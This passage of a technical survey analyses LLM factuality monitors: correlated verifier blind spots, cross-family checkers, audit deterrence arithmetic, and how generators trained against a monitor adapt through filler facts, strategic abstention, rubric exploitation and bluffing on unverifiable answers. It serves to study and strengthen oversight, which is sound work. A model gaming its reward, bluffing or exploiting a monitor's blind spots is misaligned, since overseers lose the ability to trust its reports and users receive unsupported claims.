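*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) develops this into a general theory. Each error has its own probability of passing a check, and only an answer that passes every check reaches the user. Errors that are likely to pass become a larger share of those that remain, so each further check catches a smaller share, even if no error is certain to pass. In one example, half the answers are wrong and a single check accepts 30 percent of the wrong ones on average. If the checks were independent, 0.24 percent of the answers that passed five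 checks would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, 4.7 percent would be wrong.

If the verifier also rejects some right answers, and few right answers are nearly certain to pass, a long series of checks may eventually remove right answers faster than wrong ones. Han tested the theory on simulated data, so the size of these effects in real monitors is unknown. A developer can detect a blind spot by checking a set of the generator's known errors twice. In the example with the 30 percent blind spot, both checks would miss 32.8 percent of the errors, compared with 19.4 percent if the misses were independent.

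There is little direct evidence on whether repeating a check catches more errors, and it is mixed. Litvak ran the general-purpose models on the same papers three times, and the repeats caught no additional errors. In the SPOT test, models rarely found the same errors again over eight runs, so some of their misses varied between runs. Changing the instructions may help more than repeating them. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that small models could detect most reasoning errors when given a collection of prompts with different checking strategies. Some errors that a model seems unable to detect can therefore be found with a different prompt. But the prompts that were best at finding errors also rejected up to 37.3 percent of correct proofs.

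A monitor with only five checks should rarely use two on the same claim. In the example, if 5 percent of claims are unsupported and the monitor never rejects a supported one, checking a new claim finds an error 2.8 percent of the time, while rechecking a claim that has passed finds one about 0.6 percent of the time. A second check makes sense mainly when an error would be very harmful, and it should differ from the first.

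### Checkers from a different model family

The second check can differ from the first by using a model from another *family*, a group of related models usually from one developer. Models with similar training may accept the same false claims and the same arguments. Han cites Tsui's measurements on 14 open models, which missed an average of 64.5 percent of their own errors when checking themselves but caught the same errors when they came from outside.

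*Verification Mirage* (2026) isolates this effect with questions about medical images. Six models each judged the same set of wrong answers, written by all six, without knowing which model had written which answer. After allowing for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the verifier had written it. At those odds, a verifier that accepts 30 percent of other models' errors would accept 50 to 79 percent of its own.

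The effect extends beyond self-checking. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much the share of right answers would rise if a system kept only the answers the verifier accepted. The gains were largest when the verifier came from a different model family than the solver, and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from their own family but slightly fewer from others. The gains were consistently higher on mathematical and logical tasks, so they may be smaller for a monitor that checks facts.

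*PROVE* (2026), also on medical images, measured how well models tell right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 being chance. A separate verifier scored 0.821, while models checking their own answers scored 0.726. The separate verifier was always GPT-5.4, the best of those tested, which probably explains part of the gap. But GPT-5.4 also did worst on its own answers.

A different family reduces shared errors without removing them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, much as a verifier compares a claim with a passage. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

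independent votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Here *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. By this formula, the second judge adds 0.44 of a vote and the ninth only 0.04. The correct labels came from majorities of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar overlap among ten open models, which were worth 3.51 independent judges. Differences in family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate it.

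Combining models helped considerably in the planted-error tests, where an error counted as caught if any one model reported it. Litvak's systems together caught 93 errors, compared with 71 for the best one, and the six models of Nguyen and colleagues together caught 83.3 percent, compared with 71.6 percent for the best one. Kohli's results seem to conflict with these because the judges voted, so one correct judge could not overrule eight wrong ones. Accepting any single report catches more errors but also brings in every model's false alarms, which neither planted-error test measured on its papers.

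A developer who has a choice should therefore pick a monitor from a different family than the generator, and a second checker from a third family. After that, the budget is probably better spent on better evidence than on more checkers. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), four detectors without outside evidence scored between 0.57 and 0.66 at recognising an 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers about scientists, while a method that compared the answers with complete profiles of those scientists scored 0.987. A search will seldom return such complete evidence, but the gap is far larger than any gain from changing the model family.

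### Where each error gets lost

The table follows the monitor's steps in order. Experiments support recalculation, running summaries and outside evidence to varying degrees, but the checklist for omissions and the separate question about direction are untested suggestions.

| Error | Where the monitor loses it | What could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| A missing condition or disclosure | Extraction: no claim mentions it | A checklist of what this kind of text should state |
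| A false "because" between two true statements | Splitting: neither part contains the link | Keeping the full sentence and checking the cause as its own claim |
| A confident error in an important claim | Ranking: the claim looks safe | Ranking by harm as well as doubt, plus some random checks |
| An outdated fact | Search or verdict: the record has a gap, or the monitor accepts both versions | Dated sources and a warning about gaps, tested on the monitor itself |
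| A contradiction with a distant passage | Verdict: the earlier passage is out of view | A running summary of earlier claims |
| An early mistake carried through consistently | Verdict: the text agrees with itself | Outside evidence on the first claim in the chain |
| A reversed trend or cause | Verdict: nearly all the words match the evidence | A separate question about which direction the evidence shows |
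| A claim wider than its evidence | Verdict: the evidence supports a narrower claim | A list of what the evidence does not cover |
| A wrong sign or calculation | Verdict: the change is small and local | Recalculation by a program |
| A false belief that the generator and monitor share | Ranking or verdict: the monitor sees no reason for doubt | Outside evidence and a checker from another family |
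| An error in the monitor's notes that triggers no alarm | Final decision | An automatic comparison of the notes with the alarms |

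## How a generator trained against the monitor adapts

Blind spots do more damage once a developer uses the monitor's verdicts to improve the generator, because the generator's text then shifts toward whatever the monitor passes. The shift can happen through selection, training or strategy, and only strategy requires intent.

*Selection* leaves the generator unchanged. If a system has the generator write drafts until one raises no alarm, the errors that reach the reader are no longer typical of those it makes. In the earlier example of a monitor with a 30 percent blind spot, the blind spot accounted for 68 percent of the errors that passed a single check. A developer who compares ten versions of a generator and keeps the one with the fewest alarms is also selecting for errors the monitor misses.

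Training changes the generator itself. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, each answer receives a score called a *reward*, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring answers more likely. If the monitor assigns the reward, an error it misses is rewarded as much as a correct claim. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* that a model has an incentive only in the sense that training makes a behaviour more probable. The model does not have to reason about rewards.

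*Strategy* would mean that the generator has a goal that a false claim serves, predicts what the monitor will probably check, and puts the claim where it will pass. Removing the monitor from the reward would not stop such a generator. The experiments below concern training, and their results can all be explained without strategy.

### Better scores without better facts

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how far trivial and repeated facts can raise a text's FActScore. They trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter model to fill biographies with obvious facts, such as that a footballer is a person, and another to repeat itself. The ordinary model scored 54 percent, the version with obvious facts 83 percent, and the repetitive version 78 percent. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reached 82 percent by stating obvious facts.

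Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before the verifier sees them. It drops any claim that another already implies and favours claims that are surprising given what is true of almost anyone. With Core, the ordinary model scored 50 percent, the model that stated obvious facts 36 percent, and the model that repeated itself 22 percent. The researchers produced the bad biographies on purpose, so the experiment shows that a model can raise its unfiltered score through repetition or obvious facts, but not that ordinary training would teach it to do so.

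Checkers that compare a summary with its source have a similar weakness. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, added random sentences from the source to summaries that contained an error. This raised scores on four of the six checkers, including MiniCheck, often by as much as correcting the error did. Scores from GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge the summary directly, hardly changed, but the model sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it preferred the unsupported summary to the supported one in 3.1 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent otherwise.

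A monitor that judges claims one at a time avoids part of this problem, because a true sentence does not make a false one pass. But with only five checks, each extra sentence makes it less likely that the monitor will check the false one.

### What each part of a factuality reward prevents

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a claim-level score as a training reward and added terms against the shortcuts they found. If *F* is the number of supported claims in an answer and *T* the number of all claims, the reward is

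*F* ÷ (*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's answer, otherwise 0),

where λ and μ set the weights of the second and third terms. The first term measures precision and discourages false claims. A model can satisfy it by writing very little, so the second term rewards detail. The model can then collect true claims that have little to do with the question. In an early run, the researchers asked who Leon Wildes was. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and went on with a large number of correct facts about immigration law. The third term has a language model judge whether the answer is relevant and good overall.

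The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged the preferences.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
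| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term to precision improved both factual measures but made the answers worse, so a developer who watched only those two measures would have seen steady progress. The relevance term restored the quality but slightly lowered precision. Chen and colleagues measured precision with VeriScore in both training and testing, though with different underlying models, and no person checked the answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from the generator adapting to VeriScore.

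The precision term also rewards filler by itself. A report with 40 claims, of which 2 are wrong, scores 38 ÷ 41, or 0.927. Deleting the errors raises the score to 38 ÷ 39, or 0.974, and so does leaving them in and adding 76 true but irrelevant claims.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce this method and four others. The researchers trained the same Llama model once without the relevance term and once with it, and found no measurable benefit. Precision on biographies was 36.0 percent without the term and 34.2 percent with it. On general instructions, it was 63.1 percent without the term and 62.5 percent with it. However, the runs were only 11 percent as long as the published one and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. In the first run, the average reward barely rose. The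 comparison is weak evidence against the relevance term, because the training may have been too short for any part of the reward to have much effect.

Amatya and colleagues also found that the reward rose with the number of irrelevant true claims in an answer, with or without the relevance term. But this short training did not clearly lead the model to write more of these claims, which the original model wrote too. When the researchers counted only relevant claims as correct, precision on biographies fell by 7 points for the original model and 4 for the trained one. On general instructions, it fell by 13 and 15 points, respectively.

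A generator can also adapt by claiming less. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 points for a correct answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one and gives 1 for declining to answer. If the model is right with probability *q*, an attempt earns 3*q* − 1 on average, so declining earns more whenever *q* is below two thirds. With some training settings, the model came to decline 97 to 100 percent of the training questions, although a more careful set-up prevented this. On a set of 500 hard questions, the released version answered two correctly, compared with nine for its starting model. Its score was still higher, at 5.7 percent compared with 2.0 percent, because it declined 93 percent of the questions and the score leaves out declined questions.

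### Training with a weak verifier

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked a verifier's mistakes over the course of training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should contain, and the reward depended on how many of these the verifier found. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models not used in the training then reviewed the same answers.

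Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the rubric items the model had just started getting credit for and counted how many all three reviewers rejected.

| Verifier used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Stronger | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The reward kept rising during training with the weak verifier, but by the end most of the new credit was undeserved. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak verifier did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger verifier was still improving. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in undeserved credit in medicine.

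The verifiers' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, assumed something the answer did not state, or accepted a related statement in place of the right one. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix of types was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The generator mostly produced more of the errors the verifier had accepted from the start. If that also holds for factual claims, a developer could predict much of the adaptation by testing which errors the monitor accepts before training.

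Even with the stronger verifier, judges who saw the answers without the rubric preferred the original model to the trained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness.

Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a warning sign that needs no outside reviewers. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. When training stopped closing the gap between the model with the rubric and without it, answer quality had usually stopped improving too. This signal and the reviewers' scores peaked within 100 steps of each other in all four main runs.

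### Why some verifier errors do little harm

Other studies found that training tolerates a fair amount of verifier error. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) summarises three from 2026. Plesner and colleagues found that verifier noise of up to 20 percent changed the final result by less than one point. Rad and colleagues found that noise slowed training but did not change the final result, as long as the verifier did better than chance. A comparison by Zhang suggested that the wrong programs a trained model wrote were ones the untrained model already produced.

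Li and colleagues propose that the outcome depends on whether a verifier makes the same mistake on many questions. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training reduced this share to 2.5 percent. When it accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the share averaged 16 percent after training but varied widely between runs, and the model was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the wrong answers differed.

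This happens because one set of parameters produces the answers to all the problems. If the verifier rewards a wrong answer on one problem and rejects it on the other 63, the rejections make it less likely everywhere, whereas nothing makes it less likely if the verifier accepts it on every problem. Whether wrong answers became more or less common than before training also depended on the training settings, so the contrast between the two cases is more reliable than the exact figures.

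The studies may disagree because random verifier mistakes largely cancel out, while blind spots cause the same mistake repeatedly. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. A developer with limited time should first fix the mistakes that the generator already makes on many topics.

### When training teaches bluffing

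A monitor can also encourage unsupported claims by passing statements it cannot check. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies this with a model that reads a program and reports whether it is correct. If the model reports a bug, it must supply an input that makes the program fail, which a test can confirm. Tests cannot prove that a program is correct, so the answer "correct" earns a fixed reward without being checked. The model always earns this reward when it bluffs by calling a buggy program correct.

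Which answer training favours depends on the ratio

chance that the honest answer passes × its reward ÷ reward for the bluff.

If a confirmed bug earns 1 point and 70 percent of the model's bug reports are confirmed, honest reporting earns 0.7 points on average. If a bluff earns 0.5, the ratio of the two is 1.4 and honesty earns more. The researchers trained small models in seven conditions, using logic puzzles, programs and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in bluffing. In six of the conditions, runs with a ratio far enough below 1 ended in bluffing, with at most 3 percent of answers still honest.

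When the ratio is just below 1, training becomes the race in the title, with the model's honest answers improving while bluffs crowd them out. At a ratio of 0.95 on one set of puzzles, all four runs moved toward bluffing at first but recovered to between 68 and 85 percent honest answers. When the reward for honest answers was random, with the same starting average, all four runs collapsed. The checks therefore helped by improving the honest answers as well as by rewarding them.

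Rewarding honesty more does not always help. At a reward ratio of 3, two code models wrongly called about half of the correct programs buggy. Starting with a high ratio and lowering it later worked better. On harder puzzles, this kept the model at least 67 percent honest at the lower ratio, whereas training at that ratio from the start reduced honesty to between 4 and 15 percent before it partly recovered.

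The collapsed models still contained the information they no longer reported. A simple classifier fitted to a model's internal activations before training could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart afterwards. In ten collapsed models, it correctly ranked a random pair, one puzzle of each kind, 92 to 99 percent of the time. This supports calling the behavior "bluffing", but it is not evidence of strategy, because the reward alone explains why the answers changed.

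A very cautious monitor could create the same problem in prose. Suppose a precise claim earns 1 point if the monitor approves it, while a vague statement that nobody can check always earns 0.6. The generator gets 90 percent of its precise claims right, but the monitor approves only 63 percent of supported claims, as Qwen3 8B did in the test of three verifiers. A precise claim then earns about 0.57 on average, so training favours the vague statement.

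### How much checking deters errors

A similar comparison shows how much the monitor has to check. Suppose an unsupported claim gains the generator *g* if it passes and costs it *L* if the monitor catches it. The monitor checks a random share *p* of the claims and catches a checked error with probability *r*. It therefore catches any given error with probability *p* × *r*, and the average payoff of an unsupported claim is

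(1 − *p* × *r*) × *g* − *p* × *r* × *L*.

The claim stops paying when

*p* × *r* ≥ *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*).

With *g* = 1 and *L* = 4, the right-hand side is 0.2, so a monitor that catches 60 percent of the errors it checks must check at least a third of the claims. The table applies the rule to the 40-claim report. The last column gives the penalty needed if the monitor can check only five claims.

| Chance of catching a checked error | Share to check when *L* = 4 | Checks out of 40 | Penalty needed with 5 checks |
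|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20% | 8 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 33% | 14 | 12.3 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 20 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 40 | 39 |
| 0.1 | No share is enough | – | 79 |

With a penalty of 4, no amount of checking deters the generator if *r* is below 0.2. In a true blind spot, *r* is close to zero, and no realistic penalty deters it.

The generator can follow the rule without calculating anything, because the training algorithm that Bottman and Oblomkov used pushes it, on average, towards whichever answer to a single question has the higher expected reward. The rule gives only a rough threshold, because training on one question also affects others through the shared parameters, as the multiplication experiment showed.

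A larger penalty can deter errors with fewer checks, but it also falls on supported claims that the monitor wrongly flags. Let *f* be the share of checked supported claims that it flags, and suppose that a supported claim also earns *g* when it passes. When the checks and penalty are just enough to reduce an error's expected reward to zero, false alarms reduce a supported claim's expected reward by a fraction *f* ÷ *r*. This fraction is the same whether the developer uses many checks with a small penalty or few with a large one. At 5 percent false alarms and *r* = 0.6, the loss is about 8 percent. If *f* equals *r*, the supported claim's expected reward is also zero.

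False alarms of this kind are common in some checkers. Two researchers in the reproduction study labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed with each other, VeriScore was correct on 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. A generator trained against such a checker could learn to leave out true claims that are hard to look up.

### What random checks can and cannot fix

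The rule assumes that every claim has the same chance of a check. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study what happens when the chance varies. They model applicants for benefits or loans who may misreport their circumstances, and an agency that sets an audit rate for each kind of report. An audit always exposes a false report, so misreporting earns

payment − audit rate × penalty.

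If the penalty equals *g* + *L*, this gives the condition above with *r* = 1. Applicants who misreport all choose the kind of report for which this amount is highest. A high average audit rate is therefore of little use if one valuable kind of report escapes audits.

A monitor with predictable preferences has the same weakness. Suppose it checks all 14 numerical claims in the report and none of the other 26. That is 35 percent of the claims, more than the required third. But *p* is zero for the unchecked claims, such as those about causes, so an error there carries no risk of being caught. Training would reduce the numerical errors but not the others, which might even become more common. Alarms would become rarer, and the developer could mistake this for a more accurate report.

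In the audit model, the agency announces its audit rates in advance, and the rates still deter as long as applicants cannot tell whom it will audit. A developer can therefore publish how often the monitor checks each kind of claim if the choice of individual claims stays random and hidden from the generator.

A few random checks are a weak deterrent. With the single random check suggested earlier for the 36 claims outside the top four, deterring errors among them at *r* = 0.6 would require a penalty 59 times the gain. That check is more useful for finding where errors have moved.

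Even that requires someone to recognise the errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) that if a training run's records contain only the verifier's verdicts, no one can tell from them which accepted answers are wrong, because the records would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. A monitor that rechecks a random sample of its own approvals has the same problem, so the sample should go to a stronger checker or a person.

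Moya and colleagues tested such audits on a small model that had to replace the digits in a sequence. The verifier looked only at the last two digits, and each question included a hint in which only those two were correct. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The researchers then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted each training update to make the errors they found less likely. This raised the share of correct answers to 95.2 percent, compared with 97.2 percent when they audited everything.

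The task suited random audits unusually well because there was essentially one kind of error to find, the researchers had already trained the model to make it, and the audits were always right. Catching rare errors of many kinds would require far more audits.

Deterring errors can also weaken the checking if the developer trains the monitor. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, an auditor might gain 1 point for each error it catches, lose 0.1 for each audit, and lose another 0.5 for each correct answer it challenges. With these values, auditing lowers its average reward once more than 60 percent of the answers are correct. If 95 percent of claims were supported, training would teach the auditor not to audit at all, and errors could then return. The model has no stable balance under ordinary conditions, so the researchers kept changing the rewards during training. On programming tasks,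 this reduced false answers by as much as 52 percent compared with the best alternative they tried. A simpler precaution for a monitor with a fixed budget is to set the number of checks by rule, so that training cannot reduce it.

### Changing the monitor or the reward

Rotating between monitors helps with errors that only one of them misses. If one monitor never catches a certain kind of error, another catches it 60 percent of the time, and the system picks one of the two at random for each report, *r* is 0.3. Checking two thirds of the claims then deters an error that the first monitor alone couldn't deter even by checking every claim. This follows from the rule but has no experimental support. Rotation doesn't help with errors that both monitors miss, which may be common. The two verifiers that Mahmoud and colleagues compared made nearly the same mix of mistakes, but both come from OpenAI,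 and models from different developers might overlap less.

Developers can also reward answers that are easy to check. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only answers with a valid proof, their models stayed between 90 and 99.5 percent honest. *Prover-verifier training* extends this idea to ordinary explanations. The developer trains a generator to write solutions that a weaker verifier can follow, and trains the verifier on attempts to mislead it. For a factual report, the developer could reward claims that come with a quotation from a source. But Bottman and Oblomkov's puzzles had a proof for either answer, while many true statements in prose have no readily available source, so the generator might stop making them. A verifier that accepts a related statement in place of the right one could also accept a quotation that doesn't quite support the claim.

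The most reliable way to prevent training from exploiting a monitor is to keep its verdicts out of the reward. This gives up improvements such as the 23 points of precision that Chen and colleagues gained with their main model, unless another checker supplies the reward. The developer can then train against that checker and use the monitor only to check finished text and measure progress. Mahmoud and colleagues used their three reviewers this way and so noticed that the training reward had become misleading. But the monitor becomes less independent each time the developer discards a version of the generator because the monitor flagged its claims. After many such comparisons, the surviving version may have a good record partly because the monitor misses some of its errors. The developer should therefore use the monitor sparingly to choose between versions and have someone else check a sample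 of the claims it passes.

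## Measuring how much the monitor covers

A monitor's log shows the errors it caught but not the ones it missed. To measure its error coverage, an evaluator needs a set of reports in which someone else has identified the unsupported claims. The evaluator can then also see at which step the monitor missed each error.

### Four steps, four shares

To catch an unsupported claim, the monitor has to extract it, select it for checking, find sufficient evidence and judge that evidence correctly. Error coverage is the product of the shares that survive each step:

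error coverage = share extracted × share selected × share with sufficient evidence × share judged correctly.

Each share is a fraction of the errors that made it through the previous step. If the shares are 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, the monitor catches about 20 percent of the unsupported claims. The table tracks 100 unsupported claims through the steps and shows what error coverage would be if only one step improved.

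| Step | Share | Errors left out of 100 | Coverage if this share rises by 0.1 | Coverage if this step is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 0.9 | 90 | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Selection | 0.4 | 36 | 25.2% | 50.4% |
| Evidence | 0.7 | 25 | 23.0% | 28.8% |
| Judgement | 0.8 | 20 | 22.7% | 25.2% |

Selection loses 54 of the 100 errors, about twice as many as the other three steps combined, so improving it would raise coverage the most. It may also be the hardest step to improve. With five checks per 40-claim report, a monitor that selects 40 percent of the errors already does three times as well as random selection. Picking claims at random would reduce the monitor's error coverage to about 6 percent.

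Improving one step can make another worse. Suppose a new ranking selects half of the errors by favouring obscure claims, but the search finds enough evidence for only half of those. Coverage then falls to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 18 percent. Multiplying scores from separate benchmarks hides this effect, so evaluators should follow the same errors through all four steps.

Saving the evidence behind each verdict makes the last two shares easy to separate. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models from eight families identical packets of evidence, so any difference between their verdicts came from judgement, not the search. On AVeriTeC claims, their system's safety rules, which can overturn a verdict, lowered accuracy by at least six percentage points in every combination of search methods they compared. A monitor with such rules needs a fifth share, for correct verdicts that still lead to an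 alarm after the rules are applied.

Weighting errors by harm can change which step deserves attention. Suppose one error in ten is serious and does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one. The monitor ranks claims partly by harm, so it selects most of the serious errors, but it rarely finds enough evidence about them.

| Errors | Extracted | Selected | Sufficient evidence | Judged correctly | Caught |
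|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Serious | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 19% |

The averages over all errors are still 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, and the monitor prevents about 20 percent of the harm. Perfect selection would raise this to 33 percent, while always finding sufficient evidence would raise it to 52 percent. A developer trying to reduce harm would therefore work on the search, even though counting errors would favor work on the ranking.

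### What a clean report means

The reader of a report usually knows only that the monitor raised no alarm. Bańka and Chudziak quantify how much this should reassure the reader with the *predictive value of a pass*, which is the probability that a report contains no unsupported claims, given that a partial check found none.

Let a report have *n* claims, and let a bad report have *f* unsupported ones. If the monitor checks *b* claims at random, a bad report passes with probability

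*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) ÷ C(*n*, *b*),

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims out of *n*. If a share *p* of all reports is good, then

predictive value of a pass = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

In the running example of 40 claims, 2 errors and 5 checks, *q* is 0.763. If half of all reports are good, a pass raises the probability that a report is good from 50 percent to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.763), or 57 percent. If 90 percent of reports are good, a pass raises the probability only to 92 percent.

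Adding true claims makes a pass even less reliable as evidence that a report has no errors. With two errors in each bad report and five checks, lengthening reports from 10 claims to 80 raises the share of all reports that pass from 61 to 94 percent, while the predictive value of a pass falls from 82 to 53 percent. A developer who watched only the pass rate would think the reports had improved. The effect is much weaker if the number of errors grows with the length of the report. When a fifth of the claims in bad reports were wrong at every length, the predictive value fell only from 82 to 76 percent. A pass is therefore least reliable when reports are long and the bad ones contain very few errors.

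The formula also gives the number of checks needed for a chosen level of confidence. With two errors in each bad report and even odds at the start, the numbers are:

| Claims in the report | Checks for a predictive value of 80% | Checks for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 40 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 40 | 53 |

The confidence needed to accept a report depends on the stakes. If accepting a good report gains *V* and accepting a bad one loses *L*, accepting makes sense when the predictive value is at least *L* ÷ (*V* + *L*). If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 80 percent, and five clean checks out of 40 give a predictive value well below that.

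These results assume that the monitor picks claims at random and always judges them correctly. Bańka and Chudziak built reports from benchmark claims and found pass rates very close to the formula, but they used the benchmark's own labels as the checker, so the experiment mainly confirms the arithmetic. For a real monitor, the first assumption underestimates how many errors it catches, and the second overestimates it. If a random check exposes only 56 percent of the errors it lands on (0.7 × 0.8), a bad report passes 86 percent of the time and a pass is worth 54 percent. Good selection more than makes up for this. A monitor that has a 20 percent chance of catching each error, independently of the other, passes a bad report 64 percent of the time, so a pass is worth 61 percent.

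The calculation needs an estimate of how many errors bad reports contain and how often the monitor catches them. An evaluator can get one by planting errors, by re-checking a sample of claims or by comparing two monitors.

### Planting known errors

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested a checker built on GPT-5 by planting errors in five published papers, each co-authored by at least one of them. They made three altered copies of each paper and put six errors into each copy. The checker found an average of 60 percent of the 90 errors over three runs.

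That figure doesn't measure false alarms, because a published paper can contain real mistakes that nobody planted. To measure false alarms, the researchers went through 316 problems that the checker had reported in 60 unaltered papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83 percent.

Together the two figures give an estimate of the errors that remain. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 papers. If 83 percent of these are real and the checker finds 60 percent of real mistakes, the average paper contains about 6.5. If it finds only 45 percent, the average is about 8.7. The estimate is valid only if planted errors are as easy to find as real ones.

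Planted errors may well be easier to detect than real ones. In the citation test *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1 detected 85 percent of the false references made by altering real ones, but only 66 percent of those that a language model had invented. Teo and colleagues found an even larger gap between planted and real errors. A strong generator's own errors fit the surrounding text because the same model wrote both, while a planted error often contradicts a sentence that the evaluator forgot to change. Planting errors also distorts how the monitor selects claims to verify. If it ranks claims by the generator's doubt, an altered date will stand out because the generator considered it unlikely, but a wrong date that the generator believed will not.

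Natural errors avoid these problems, but collecting them takes a lot of work. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 real peer reviews with the papers under review and found false statements in only 20 of the reviews, or 1.7 percent. A sample that small also gives an imprecise estimate of how much a monitor catches. If a monitor caught 12 of the 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent.

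In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) describe a middle category, in which a model makes its own errors under conditions that researchers arrange. For example, an evaluator could have the generator write about obscure companies without access to search, then label the results. The errors would still be the generator's own, but they would be more frequent than in ordinary use.

An alarm should count as a catch only if it identifies the actual error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *FindTheFlaws* that most experiments on overseeing stronger models record only whether a judge rejected a flawed answer. Their collection marks where each flaw is, so that a judge gets no credit for rejecting an answer for the wrong reason.

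### Re-checking a random sample

The most direct way to find what the monitor missed is to have a stronger checker or a person review a random sample of the claims it did not flag. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that labels on selected items alone cannot put a useful upper bound on the number missed. An evaluator who looks only at selected claims would see the same results even if every unselected claim were false, so those results cannot rule that out.

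Suppose the monitor processes 100 reports containing 4,000 claims and raises 40 alarms, and people confirm them all. A stronger checker then examines a random 300 of the other 3,960 claims and finds 12 unsupported. At that rate, the monitor missed about 12 ÷ 300 × 3,960, or 158, errors. Its estimated error coverage is therefore 40 ÷ (40 + 158), or about 20 percent. Because the sample contains only 12 errors, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, about 13 to 33 percent.

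If the sample contains no errors at all, the error rate among the unflagged claims is, with 95 percent confidence, at most

1 − 0.05^(1/*m*),

where *m* is the number of claims in the sample. For 100 clean claims the limit is 3 percent, and for 300 it is 1 percent. This works for a large collection of reports but offers no shortcut for a single one. To be 95 percent sure of finding a lone error among the 35 claims that the monitor left unchecked in one report, the evaluator would have to check 34 of them.

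It helps to draw separate samples from the claims that the monitor never selected and the claims that it checked and passed. With the four shares from the start of this section and no false alarms, about 4 percent of the unselected claims would be wrong, compared with 7 percent of the passed claims. The second group is worse because the monitor chose claims that looked doubtful. It is also much smaller, so a single random sample would contain few of its errors.

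A sample drawn from the monitor's list of claims will leave out whatever the extractor dropped, so the sample must come from the text itself. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) shows how much a check of the full text can find. Four models read the same selected passages from 15,600 annual company reports and recorded whether each report stated a numerical limit that a borrower had to meet. Two stronger models then read a sample of the reports in full. Gun estimates that about 5 percent of the reports that all four models marked "no" did state such a limit, and that all four missed one in eight of the reports that stated one.

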